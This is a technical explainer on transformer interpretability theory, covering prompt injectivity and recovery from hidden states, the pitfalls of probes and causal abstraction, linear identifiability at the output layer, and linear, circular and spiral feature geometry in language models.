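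Nikolaou and colleagues' result covers gradient descent and SGD, but not Adam. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to any optimizer whose steps never collapse a region of possible weights to zero volume, and counts Adam among them. However, its supporting update formula is for plain gradient descent and omits Adam's rescaling, so the result for Adam is plausible but less firmly established.

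### Searching for collisions in real models

Computers can store only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set has measure zero. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out collisions in any model that runs on a computer, and researchers have to test for them.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection of texts. In each model, they compared the last-position vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The smallest distances were far above that:

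| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of code, most of which differed only in the number of line breaks at the end. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B this produced about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These searches still cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

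Another test used 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, each followed by the same sentence about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, cut off before the word "dog". The models predicted "dog" every time, but the last-position vectors still differed from passage to passage. In the last layer, the smallest distance between any two of these vectors was 3.5 in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama. The vector therefore keeps information about earlier text that doesn't affect the predicted word.

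Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. The vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model produces a matching vector. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested on GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered every prompt from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. SipIt requires the model's weights, and it doesn't solve the harder problem of recovering a prompt from the last vector alone.

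Rounding the weights did not cause collisions. In one comparison, the smallest last-layer distance in Llama 3.1-8B was 1.27 at full precision and 2.28 with 4-bit weights. A model with rounded weights can still compute finely spaced activations, so rounding the activations is a more direct test. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

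von Strauss also measured how far the vector moves for each token that differs between two prompts. For the hardest pairs, this distance shrank as prompts grew longer. It showed no clear trend while a small GPT-2 model trained, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't push prompts toward collision.

### How much a stored vector can hold

When vectors are stored at finite precision, some long prompts must produce the same vector, whatever the weights. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^n\approx2^{15.6n}$ prompts of length $n$. From 4,199 tokens on, there are more prompts than possible vectors, so at least two prompts must share one. If each number has only 4 bits, this happens from about 1,050 tokens.

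This means that the last vector, as a computer stores it, can't be a lossless record of every long prompt. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns real numbers with unlimited precision.

Almost all of those prompts are random strings of tokens, so the limit for ordinary text is higher. Llama 3.1-8B's perplexity of 10.2, from the rounding experiment described earlier, corresponds to about 3.35 bits per token. At that rate, there are roughly $2^{3.35n}$ likely texts of $n$ tokens. They outnumber the possible stored vectors once $n$ reaches about 19,600. Llama 3.1-8B has a stream of this width and accepts about 128,000 tokens, so its last vector can't distinguish all ordinary texts of that length.

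The counting argument doesn't identify which prompts collide, and it doesn't undermine the theorem's practical relevance for short prompts. It also doesn't force collisions when the vectors at all positions are taken together, because they supply 65,536 bits per token and identifying a token takes only 15.6. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat stored hidden states like the text itself. That argument still holds for systems that keep the states for every position, which are the states SipIt uses.

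### What a successful probe shows

Suppose a prompt contains the product of two large primes. The prompt determines the factors, so if every prompt has its own vector, some function maps the vectors to the factors. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute this function by recovering the number and then factoring it. The probe would be right every time even if the model could not factor numbers.

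So we learn almost nothing about the model from the mere fact that a probe succeeds. We learn more when a simple probe succeeds after training on few examples, because it can't do much of the computation itself. Much of the field relies on linear probes for this reason. It also relies on evidence that many useful features are linearly readable.

Even a simple probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the property. In the "dog" test, for example, a probe might detect whether the Wikipedia passage was about sports, even though the model predicts the same word either way. A probe that flags dangerous requests may be detecting dangerous words in the prompt rather than a judgment by the model. Showing that the model uses a property requires an intervention, such as activation patching.

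### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by memorizing its training data. A probe that labels parts of speech can learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabels the whole dataset to match. "Walk" might now be an adjective wherever it appears.

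The researcher trains the same kind of probe on both sets of labels and compares them:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe that predicts both real and arbitrary labels well has enough capacity to memorize the arbitrary ones, so its accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence that the representation encodes them. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small MLPs with similar accuracy on parts of speech, meaning the linear probes were less accurate on arbitrary labels.

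Selectivity can mislead, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption in control tasks that activations can't contain the random labels. But each random label depends only on the word, and activations usually identify the word. The injectivity theorem supports this objection, since a vector that determines the input also determines any labeling of it. Selectivity therefore measures how easily a probe learns arbitrary labels, and it can't separate what the activations contain from what the probe adds.

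A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will recover the correct answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but breaks any other. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

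The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. High selectivity is reasonable evidence that the probe didn't just memorize its labels, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the property.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interventions can fail in a similar way if the researcher has too much freedom in choosing them. *Causal abstraction* tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher looks for an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, copy the values of those coordinates from one run into another, apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations, and let the network finish. The test succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

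Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task passes this test perfectly on any network that solves the task. The proof requires that the activations at every layer identify the input, which they show is almost always true of transformers with random weights. It also assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

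The proof relies on the freedom to choose $\phi$. Because an activation identifies its input, $\phi$ can compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have and store it in the assigned coordinates. When copying those coordinates from another run creates a combination that no normal input produces, $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to an unused activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map performs the algorithm's computation, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

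Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each text introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then described one of them giving something away. The model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm matched models with random weights perfectly on held-out examples. It also matched fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models that never learned the task, though less accurately.

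In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect matches throughout training, even though the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. A linear map improved as the model's performance did, and gave a near-perfect match only at the end of training. So in this experiment, only the linear map distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

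The type of map can also change where a variable appears to be. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the comparison results were much easier to find with linear maps in the first two layers than in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. One proposed algorithm for the small network stayed near 50% accuracy even with the nonlinear map, probably because the map wasn't flexible enough. So limits on the map and its training data do prevent some false matches in practice. But Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm therefore depends on which kinds of maps the researcher allows, and allowing only linear maps assumes something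 about how the network represents features. Researchers can at least run the same search on a network with random weights to see how much of the match comes from the map.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple or have too little training data. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1 depending on whether a sentence is a question, and another is 1 or −1 depending on whether it is in French. A linear probe can detect either property perfectly. But when the task is to detect whether exactly one of them holds, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a probe with one hidden layer can get all four.

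Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, shows how hard it can be to read information that is present. Badger froze several language models and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the whole prompt from the last position's final vector. This table gives the share of tokens that the decoder recovered:

| Model | 16-token prompts | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
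|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

In a similar experiment with a small transformer and 512-token prompts, the decoder recovered 5.0% of tokens after ordinary language-model training and 4.7% before any training. Badger concludes that language models keep little information about their input, but agrees that different prompts in a finite dataset almost always have different vectors. The conclusion seems to contradict the theorem because Badger counts as information only what a decoder can learn to extract with a limited amount of computing, about 96 hours on one older GPU.

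When Badger used the same procedure on a small transformer trained to reproduce its input, the decoder recovered 33.5% of tokens from 512-token prompts, so it was not simply incapable of the task. The training objective thus affects how easily a decoder can read the information, even when the vector determines the prompt in both cases. These prompts are also far too short for the counting argument to explain the failures. With prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, some information must be missing from the last vector, but it may still be available at earlier positions.

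## The output layer: where linear structure can be proved

Linear probes and linear alignment maps assume that a network represents features linearly. The transformer's equations partly support this assumption at the output layer, because the model computes its logits from its last state with a linear map.

Let $x$ now stand for a whole text, $f(x)$ for the model's final state after the last normalization, and $g(y)$ for the column of $W_U$ that belongs to token $y$. The output softmax is then

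$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

The state depends only on the text, and $g$ depends only on the candidate token. Some models also add a fixed bias to each token's logit. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) handles this bias by giving $f(x)$ an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

### Log-odds are linear in the final state

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the denominator:

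$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)$$

This is an identity, so it holds even in a model with random weights. For any two tokens $y_1$ and $y_2$, a linear probe with weights $g(y_1)-g(y_2)$ gives the exact difference between their logits.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the normalized final state was (1.4, 0.2). Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with columns A = (2, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). Their logits are 3.0, 1.4 and 0.2. The log-odds of A over B are 1.6, which is also the dot product of the state with (1, 1), the difference between the two columns. Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the state raises these log-odds by exactly 1, whatever the text. (This holds for a vector added after the last normalization. Before it, the effect depends on the length of the stream.)

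So "features as directions" is provable for one kind of feature, the preference for one token over another. This does not show that human concepts line up with such directions. In one well-known pattern, $g(\text{easy})-g(\text{easiest})$ is parallel to $g(\text{lucky})-g(\text{luckiest})$. Marconato and colleagues prove that two such differences are parallel, in the part of the space that affects probabilities, exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs stay proportional in every text. The architecture does not require "easy" and "lucky" to behave alike in this way, so if they do, the model probably learned it from the language.

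### Logits fill at most $d$ dimensions

The logits for $n$ texts form a matrix with one row per text. This matrix is the product of the $n\times d$ matrix of final states and $W_U$, so its rank is at most $d$. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 8,192, so its logits span at most 6.4% of the available dimensions.

In the three-token example, the logits satisfy $z_A=2z_B+z_C$ for any input text, because the columns satisfy the same relation. Whenever B and C both have positive logits, A therefore has a higher logit than either.

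Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) checked the bound on models whose weights they couldn't see. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they worked out the widths of five OpenAI models from their outputs, with the company's permission. The widths were 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed all five and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make such measurements harder.

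The rank can never exceed $d$, but it can be lower. It equals $d$ only if the final states and the columns of $W_U$ each span all $d$ dimensions. Carlini and colleagues consider a lower rank very unlikely, and in five of six open models they measured the true width or one less. In the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the outputs span only 757 of the model's 768 dimensions at the precision of the measurement.

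A different output layer could avoid the bound. Carlini and colleagues mention using two matrices with a nonlinear step between them and an intermediate layer wider than the vocabulary. This would take a lot of memory and compute, since the second matrix alone would have more entries than the square of the vocabulary size.

### Each model's logits lie on its own ellipsoid

The last normalization adds a second constraint. With a gain of 1, the final state in the example always has length $\sqrt2$, so $z_B^2+z_C^2=2$ for every text (here, $1.4^2+0.2^2=2$). This constraint and $z_A=2z_B+z_C$ together confine the three logits to an ellipse. If B's column were (2, 0), the ellipse would have a different shape.

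*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) develops the general case. $W_U$ maps the ellipsoid of normalized states, described earlier, into vocabulary space. The ellipsoid has one fewer dimension with LayerNorm than with RMSNorm. The small constant under the normalization's square root leaves the logits slightly inside the ellipsoid's surface, and this gap is smaller in larger models.

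They tested whether the ellipsoid identifies a model, using outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' $d$-dimensional subspaces, so that only the ellipsoid could distinguish them. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

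The final normalization guarantees that an ellipsoid exists, and training determines its shape. A model that ends with Dynamic Tanh instead of LayerNorm or RMSNorm might not have one.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this in disputes over harmful outputs. A trusted third party could hold a provider's ellipsoid and check whether a given output came from the provider's model. Faking such an output appears to require knowing the ellipsoid. They roughly extrapolate that computing the ellipsoid of a 70-billion-parameter model from its outputs would take thousands of years. But the check requires the probabilities as well as the text, and few providers release those. Altering the outputs also erases the signature.

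### Two models with the same probabilities

If two separately trained models give every token the same probability after every text, then under a mild condition a single invertible matrix maps one model's final states to the other's. This result is known as *linear identifiability* and goes back to 2021 work by Roeder and others. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state it clearly in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

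The *diversity condition* requires that the final states and the differences between token columns each span all $d$ dimensions. Vectors are columns, $y_0$ is a fixed reference token, and $g_0(y)=g(y)-g(y_0)$. A tilde marks the second model.

1. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so $f(x)\cdot g_0(y)=\tilde f(x)\cdot\tilde g_0(y)$ for every text and token.
2. Choose $d$ tokens whose vectors $g_0(y)$ are linearly independent, and put these vectors side by side in a matrix $L$. Then $L^\top f(x)=\tilde L^\top\tilde f(x)$.
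3. $L$ is invertible, so $f(x)=A\tilde f(x)$ with $A=L^{-\top}\tilde L^\top$. The matrix $A$ is the same for every text.
4. The states $f(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions, which is only possible if $A$ is invertible. The token vectors then obey $g_0(y)=A^{-\top}\tilde g_0(y)$.

The converse is easy to check, since $(Af)\cdot(A^{-\top}g)=f\cdot g$. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

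| | Original model | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| State for text 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| State for text 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Column for "yes" | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Column for "no" | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Logits for text 1 (yes, no) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Logits for text 2 (yes, no) | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Cosine similarity of the two states | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity of the two columns | 0.71 | 0 |

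No probability changes, but two perpendicular states are now 45 degrees apart, and the two token columns have become perpendicular. If someone concluded that the two texts were unrelated from the first model and similar from the second, the difference would come only from the choice of coordinates. Linear probes carry over, because a probe with weights $w$ on the first model gives the same readings as one with weights $A^{-\top}w$ on the second. Parallel directions also stay parallel.

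As in the rest of the residual stream, normalization removes most of this freedom. The states in the right-hand column have lengths 1 and 1.41, so they can't both come out of an RMSNorm with a gain of 1. Suppose two models of the same width both end in RMSNorm, and we move their gains into $W_U$. If the texts are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection can relate the models' final states. Carlini and colleagues likewise conclude that the outputs determine $W_U$ up to a rotation or reflection.

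For such models, the cosine similarity between two final states is therefore meaningful before the gain but not after it, because models with different gains can compute the same function.

The diversity condition holds for almost all weights if the vocabulary is larger than the width, but trained models can come close to violating it. GPT-2 Small's 11 missing dimensions mean that either its states or its token columns fail to span the space, at the precision Carlini and colleagues could measure.

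### What "all or none" means

Marconato and colleagues drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different widths. In their counterexample, which lacks diversity, three tokens have the columns (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which differ only in the second coordinate. The state (5, 2) gives logits of 5, 7 and 3, and the state (−5, 2) gives −5, −3 and −7. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both states give the same probabilities. A second model could therefore flip the sign of the first coordinate for some texts and not for others, and no linear map would then relate the two models' states.

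The first coordinate is invisible, meaning that it doesn't affect the output. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with the same vocabulary have the same next-token distribution if and only if the visible parts of their states and token vectors are related by matching invertible linear maps. The invisible parts can differ in any way. The two models must have the same number of visible dimensions even if their widths differ, so this number is a property of the distribution.

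They then ask which linear properties must be shared by all models with the same distribution. Their main one, *relational linearity*, concerns a text $s$ followed by a question $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model has this property if the state after the question is a fixed linear function of the state before it, at least in the directions that matter for the answer:

$$f(s,q)=B_q\,f(s)+b_q$$

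The matrix $B_q$ and vector $b_q$ depend on the question but not on the text. If we take the dot product of both sides with $\delta=g(\text{yes})-g(\text{no})$, we get the log-odds of "yes" over "no":

$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes}\mid s,q)}{p(\text{no}\mid s,q)}=f(s)\cdot(B_q^\top\delta)+b_q\cdot\delta$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the state before the question is asked. Relational linearity therefore implies that a linear probe can predict the model's answer. Under some further conditions, it also implies that a concept has its own linear subspace and that adding a vector can change one answer without changing others.

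By the "all or none" theorem, if one model has relational linearity for a question, so does every other model with the same distribution, provided the property involves only visible directions. This requirement applies both to the directions that separate the answers and to those the probe reads from. Under the diversity condition every direction is visible, so the requirement is always met. Parallelism carries over only within the visible part.

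Whether the answer is "all" or "none" for a particular question depends on the distribution, which the model learns from data. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to expect a linear direction for honesty or danger. It does imply that if two models have exactly the same distribution, a linear property in the visible part of one can't be an accident of that training run.

Exact equality is also a strong premise. It would hold if both models matched the true distribution of text perfectly, but Marconato and colleagues point out that softmax gives every sequence some probability, even though many never occur in real text. They also note that researchers often see parallel vectors in plots of the largest directions of variation, where large invisible components would hide them. Those components must therefore be small in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Perhaps the models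 satisfy the diversity condition, or training tends to produce simpler solutions.

### Why training might produce linear concepts

Explaining why linear concepts arise at all requires assumptions about the data. Jiang and others (2024) assume that hidden concepts generate the text. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the analysis by Jiang and others shows that softmax combined with the usual training loss promotes linear structure in the states used for prediction.

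Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, object that Jiang and others assume an invertible relation between concepts and text. A speaker's intent may leave no trace in a sentence, and different combinations of concepts can produce the same words. Liu and colleagues let discrete concepts $c$, with any causal links among them, generate both the text and the next token. If the next token depends on the text only through the concepts, then for every combination $c$,

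$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(y\mid c)+\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x,y)$$

Suppose a model has learned the true distribution. Comparing several tokens with a reference token makes the left side linear in $f(x)$, as before. On the right, the first term doesn't depend on the text and the second is what the text reveals about the concepts. If the last term has little effect, the result is

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c\mid x)\big]_c+b$$

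where the bracket lists one number for each combination of concept values. The final state is then approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts. Changing one binary concept moves the state along a fixed direction, which would explain why both probes and steering vectors work.

The conditions for ignoring the last term are demanding. The text and next token together must almost determine the concepts, and the tokens being compared must imply nearly the same concept probabilities. But the entries of $A$ are built from the differences between those probabilities, so the second condition shrinks the linear term along with the error, and the error may not be small relative to the linear term. $A$ also compresses heavily, since twenty binary concepts have about a million combinations, far more than the width of any current model. The formula therefore doesn't mean that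 each concept can be recovered from the state.

The evidence from real models is consistent with the theory but weak. For each of 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues used word pairs that differ in that concept to compute a direction and train a linear classifier. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, each classifier lined up with its own concept's direction and much less with the other 26. The match is unsurprising because the same pairs produced both the direction and the classifier. The weaker alignment with other concepts is also little evidence, since even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions, according to work cited by Lee and colleagues.

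### Why the proofs stop at the last layer

All these arguments start from the formula for $p(y\mid x)$, in which $f(x)$ is the state that $W_U$ multiplies. Lee and colleagues stress that the guarantees therefore apply only to the last layer, and that using them to support claims about earlier layers goes beyond what anyone has proved.

The derivation does not extend to earlier layers. More attention heads, MLPs and normalizations lie between a middle layer and the output, so log-odds are no longer a linear function of the middle layer's state. One network could store a quantity $t$ in a middle layer and another could store $t^3$, with later layers that undo the cube. Their outputs would be identical, but no linear map turns $t$ into $t^3$ for all values of $t$. A particular architecture may rule out some of these alternatives, but Nielsen and colleagues note that it is an open problem which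 ones.

This gap matters because most probes and steering vectors operate on middle layers. Researchers find a good deal of linear structure there, but this is an empirical finding about trained models. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers in 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", compared with two in 2022. Many of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify using a linear tool, often without regard to the layer.

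### Similar probabilities don't guarantee similar states

Even at the last layer, linear identifiability requires the two models' output distributions to be exactly equal, and those of real models are at best close. Closeness is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the probability one of the models assigns to each token. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' final states are far from linearly related.

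The construction gives all token vectors the same length $\rho$ and makes each text's state closer in direction to the correct token's vector than to any other. The second model has the same arrangement with the tokens shuffled, so each token has different neighbors. As $\rho$ grows, the states don't change, but both models become almost certain of the correct token and their predictions converge.

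| Length of token vectors $\rho$ | KL divergence | Similarity of final states (1 if linearly related) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Two models can have a small KL divergence and still disagree strongly about unlikely outputs. For example, two image classifiers might both give "automobile" a probability of 0.9999, while one gives "truck" 100 times the probability of "horse" and the other does the reverse. Their log-odds for that pair differ by 9.2, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0005 because the two labels together have a probability of 0.0001. The same can happen in language models, since often only a few next tokens are plausible. The identifiability proof uses all log-odds equally, including those between tokens the model would almost never produce.

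Trained networks can also perform about equally well without having similar states. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final state on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Two runs reached nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity of their states was 0.55. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. These runs aren't an example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Language models also have far more than two dimensions in their final state, and in a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar states.

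Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on how much differences in log-probability vary across texts and tokens, which gives unlikely tokens full weight. If two models are within $\varepsilon$ by this measure, the dissimilarity of their states is at most $2d\varepsilon$ after a suitable linear change of coordinates. For a width of 4,096, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00012. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply. A developer who compresses or retrains a model and finds almost the same predictions can't assume without retesting that a probe on the final state still works, even after a linear adjustment.

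## Features inside the network: directions, superposition and curved shapes

Nobody has proved that features in the middle layers must be directions, so researchers have tested the idea one feature at a time. Many of the features tested are directions, but others form circles or more complicated curves. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding unknown features, can also score well on untrained networks.

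### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction $v_i$ and the activation is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$x=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+\dots$$

The number $a_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. A feature can be a complicated function of the text, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

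Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but none can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone making such a claim should specify the model, the layer, the feature and the test data, and whether the model actually uses the information or it is merely readable.

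### Why directions are cheap to read

Every attention head and MLP reads the normalized residual stream through a matrix. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron whose input weights point the same way can respond to it in one step. If the network stores the feature in another form, such as the product of two coordinates, it has to use some of its layers to decode it.

Training tends to favor directions because nonlinear codes take extra computation to read, but a network can still learn a nonlinear code. Elhage and colleagues construct one that several layers together can read, though they expect such codes to be inefficient. A linear feature in a middle layer is therefore a learned regularity rather than a requirement of the architecture.

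*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studied GRUs trained to memorize and repeat sequences. GRUs read one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction. The number 3.7 similarly stores the digits 3 and 7 at different scales, and no linear readout of 3.7 can return the 7.

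Networks with 128 or more numbers in their hidden state learned a separate linear subspace for each position, so the linear code appeared once there was enough room. The onion code relies on vector length, so it would be harder to use in a transformer, where normalization discards the length of the residual stream vector unless the model holds some component constant.

### Othello boards and the choice of feature

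OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its only task is to predict legal next moves, and it is never given the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that a nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly. This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

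In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but labeled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer tested | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
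| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Linear, on a model with random weights | 37.0% | 37.0% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the first probe had learned almost nothing at the earliest layer.

The players take turns, so a black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves. To recover the color, a probe has to compute the exclusive-or of ownership and whether the move is odd or even, which a linear probe can't do. The model did represent the board linearly, but it had learned ownership, while the original labels described color. A failed linear probe can therefore refute the hypothesis only if the researcher has chosen the right feature.

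Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they added a direction to the stream to flip the ownership of a disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. An earlier method, which edited the activations using gradients from a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

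The board directions don't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, it often identifies the legal moves before the layer where a probe can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules when few squares remain empty.

Whether a feature becomes linear can also depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues describe 2025 work by Merullo and others, who tested relations between words in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Relations whose words often appeared together in the training data, such as country and capital, were approximately linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, were not. Each model's architecture was the same for both kinds of relation, so it can't account for the difference.

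### Circles and spirals

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need more than one dimension. It calls a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. For example, a location splits into latitude and longitude, but a point on a circle doesn't split this way because each coordinate restricts what the other can be.

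"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" groups the directions in SAE dictionaries by cosine similarity and examines the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, intervening on these circles affected the models' answers to calendar arithmetic questions.

A circle suits this task because the same rotation of about 103 degrees moves any day forward by two, whether from Tuesday to Thursday or from Saturday to Monday. A matrix can perform this rotation. If the days lay along a line from 1 to 7, the model would need an extra step to wrap around at the end of the week.

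Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition (in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B) and for the periodic table (in Llama 3 70B). They also note that the clearest linear features tend to appear in middle layers, while studies have most often found nonlinear ones in the last layer. The proofs of linear structure cover only the last layer, so this pattern still needs an explanation.

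If a direction means a single dimension, the circles are counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues propose a modest revision, in which an activation is a sum of features that each occupy their own low-dimensional, nearly perpendicular subspace. Linear methods can still find such a subspace, but adding a fixed steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so it can't follow the circle.

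A circle in a plot can also suggest more structure than the model represents. Researchers usually draw it through seven average activations, one per day of the week, and interpolate the curve between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the interpolated points mean anything, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28, near the output, produced a smoother change.

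Engels and colleagues had suggested that positions between two days might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that mentioning a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

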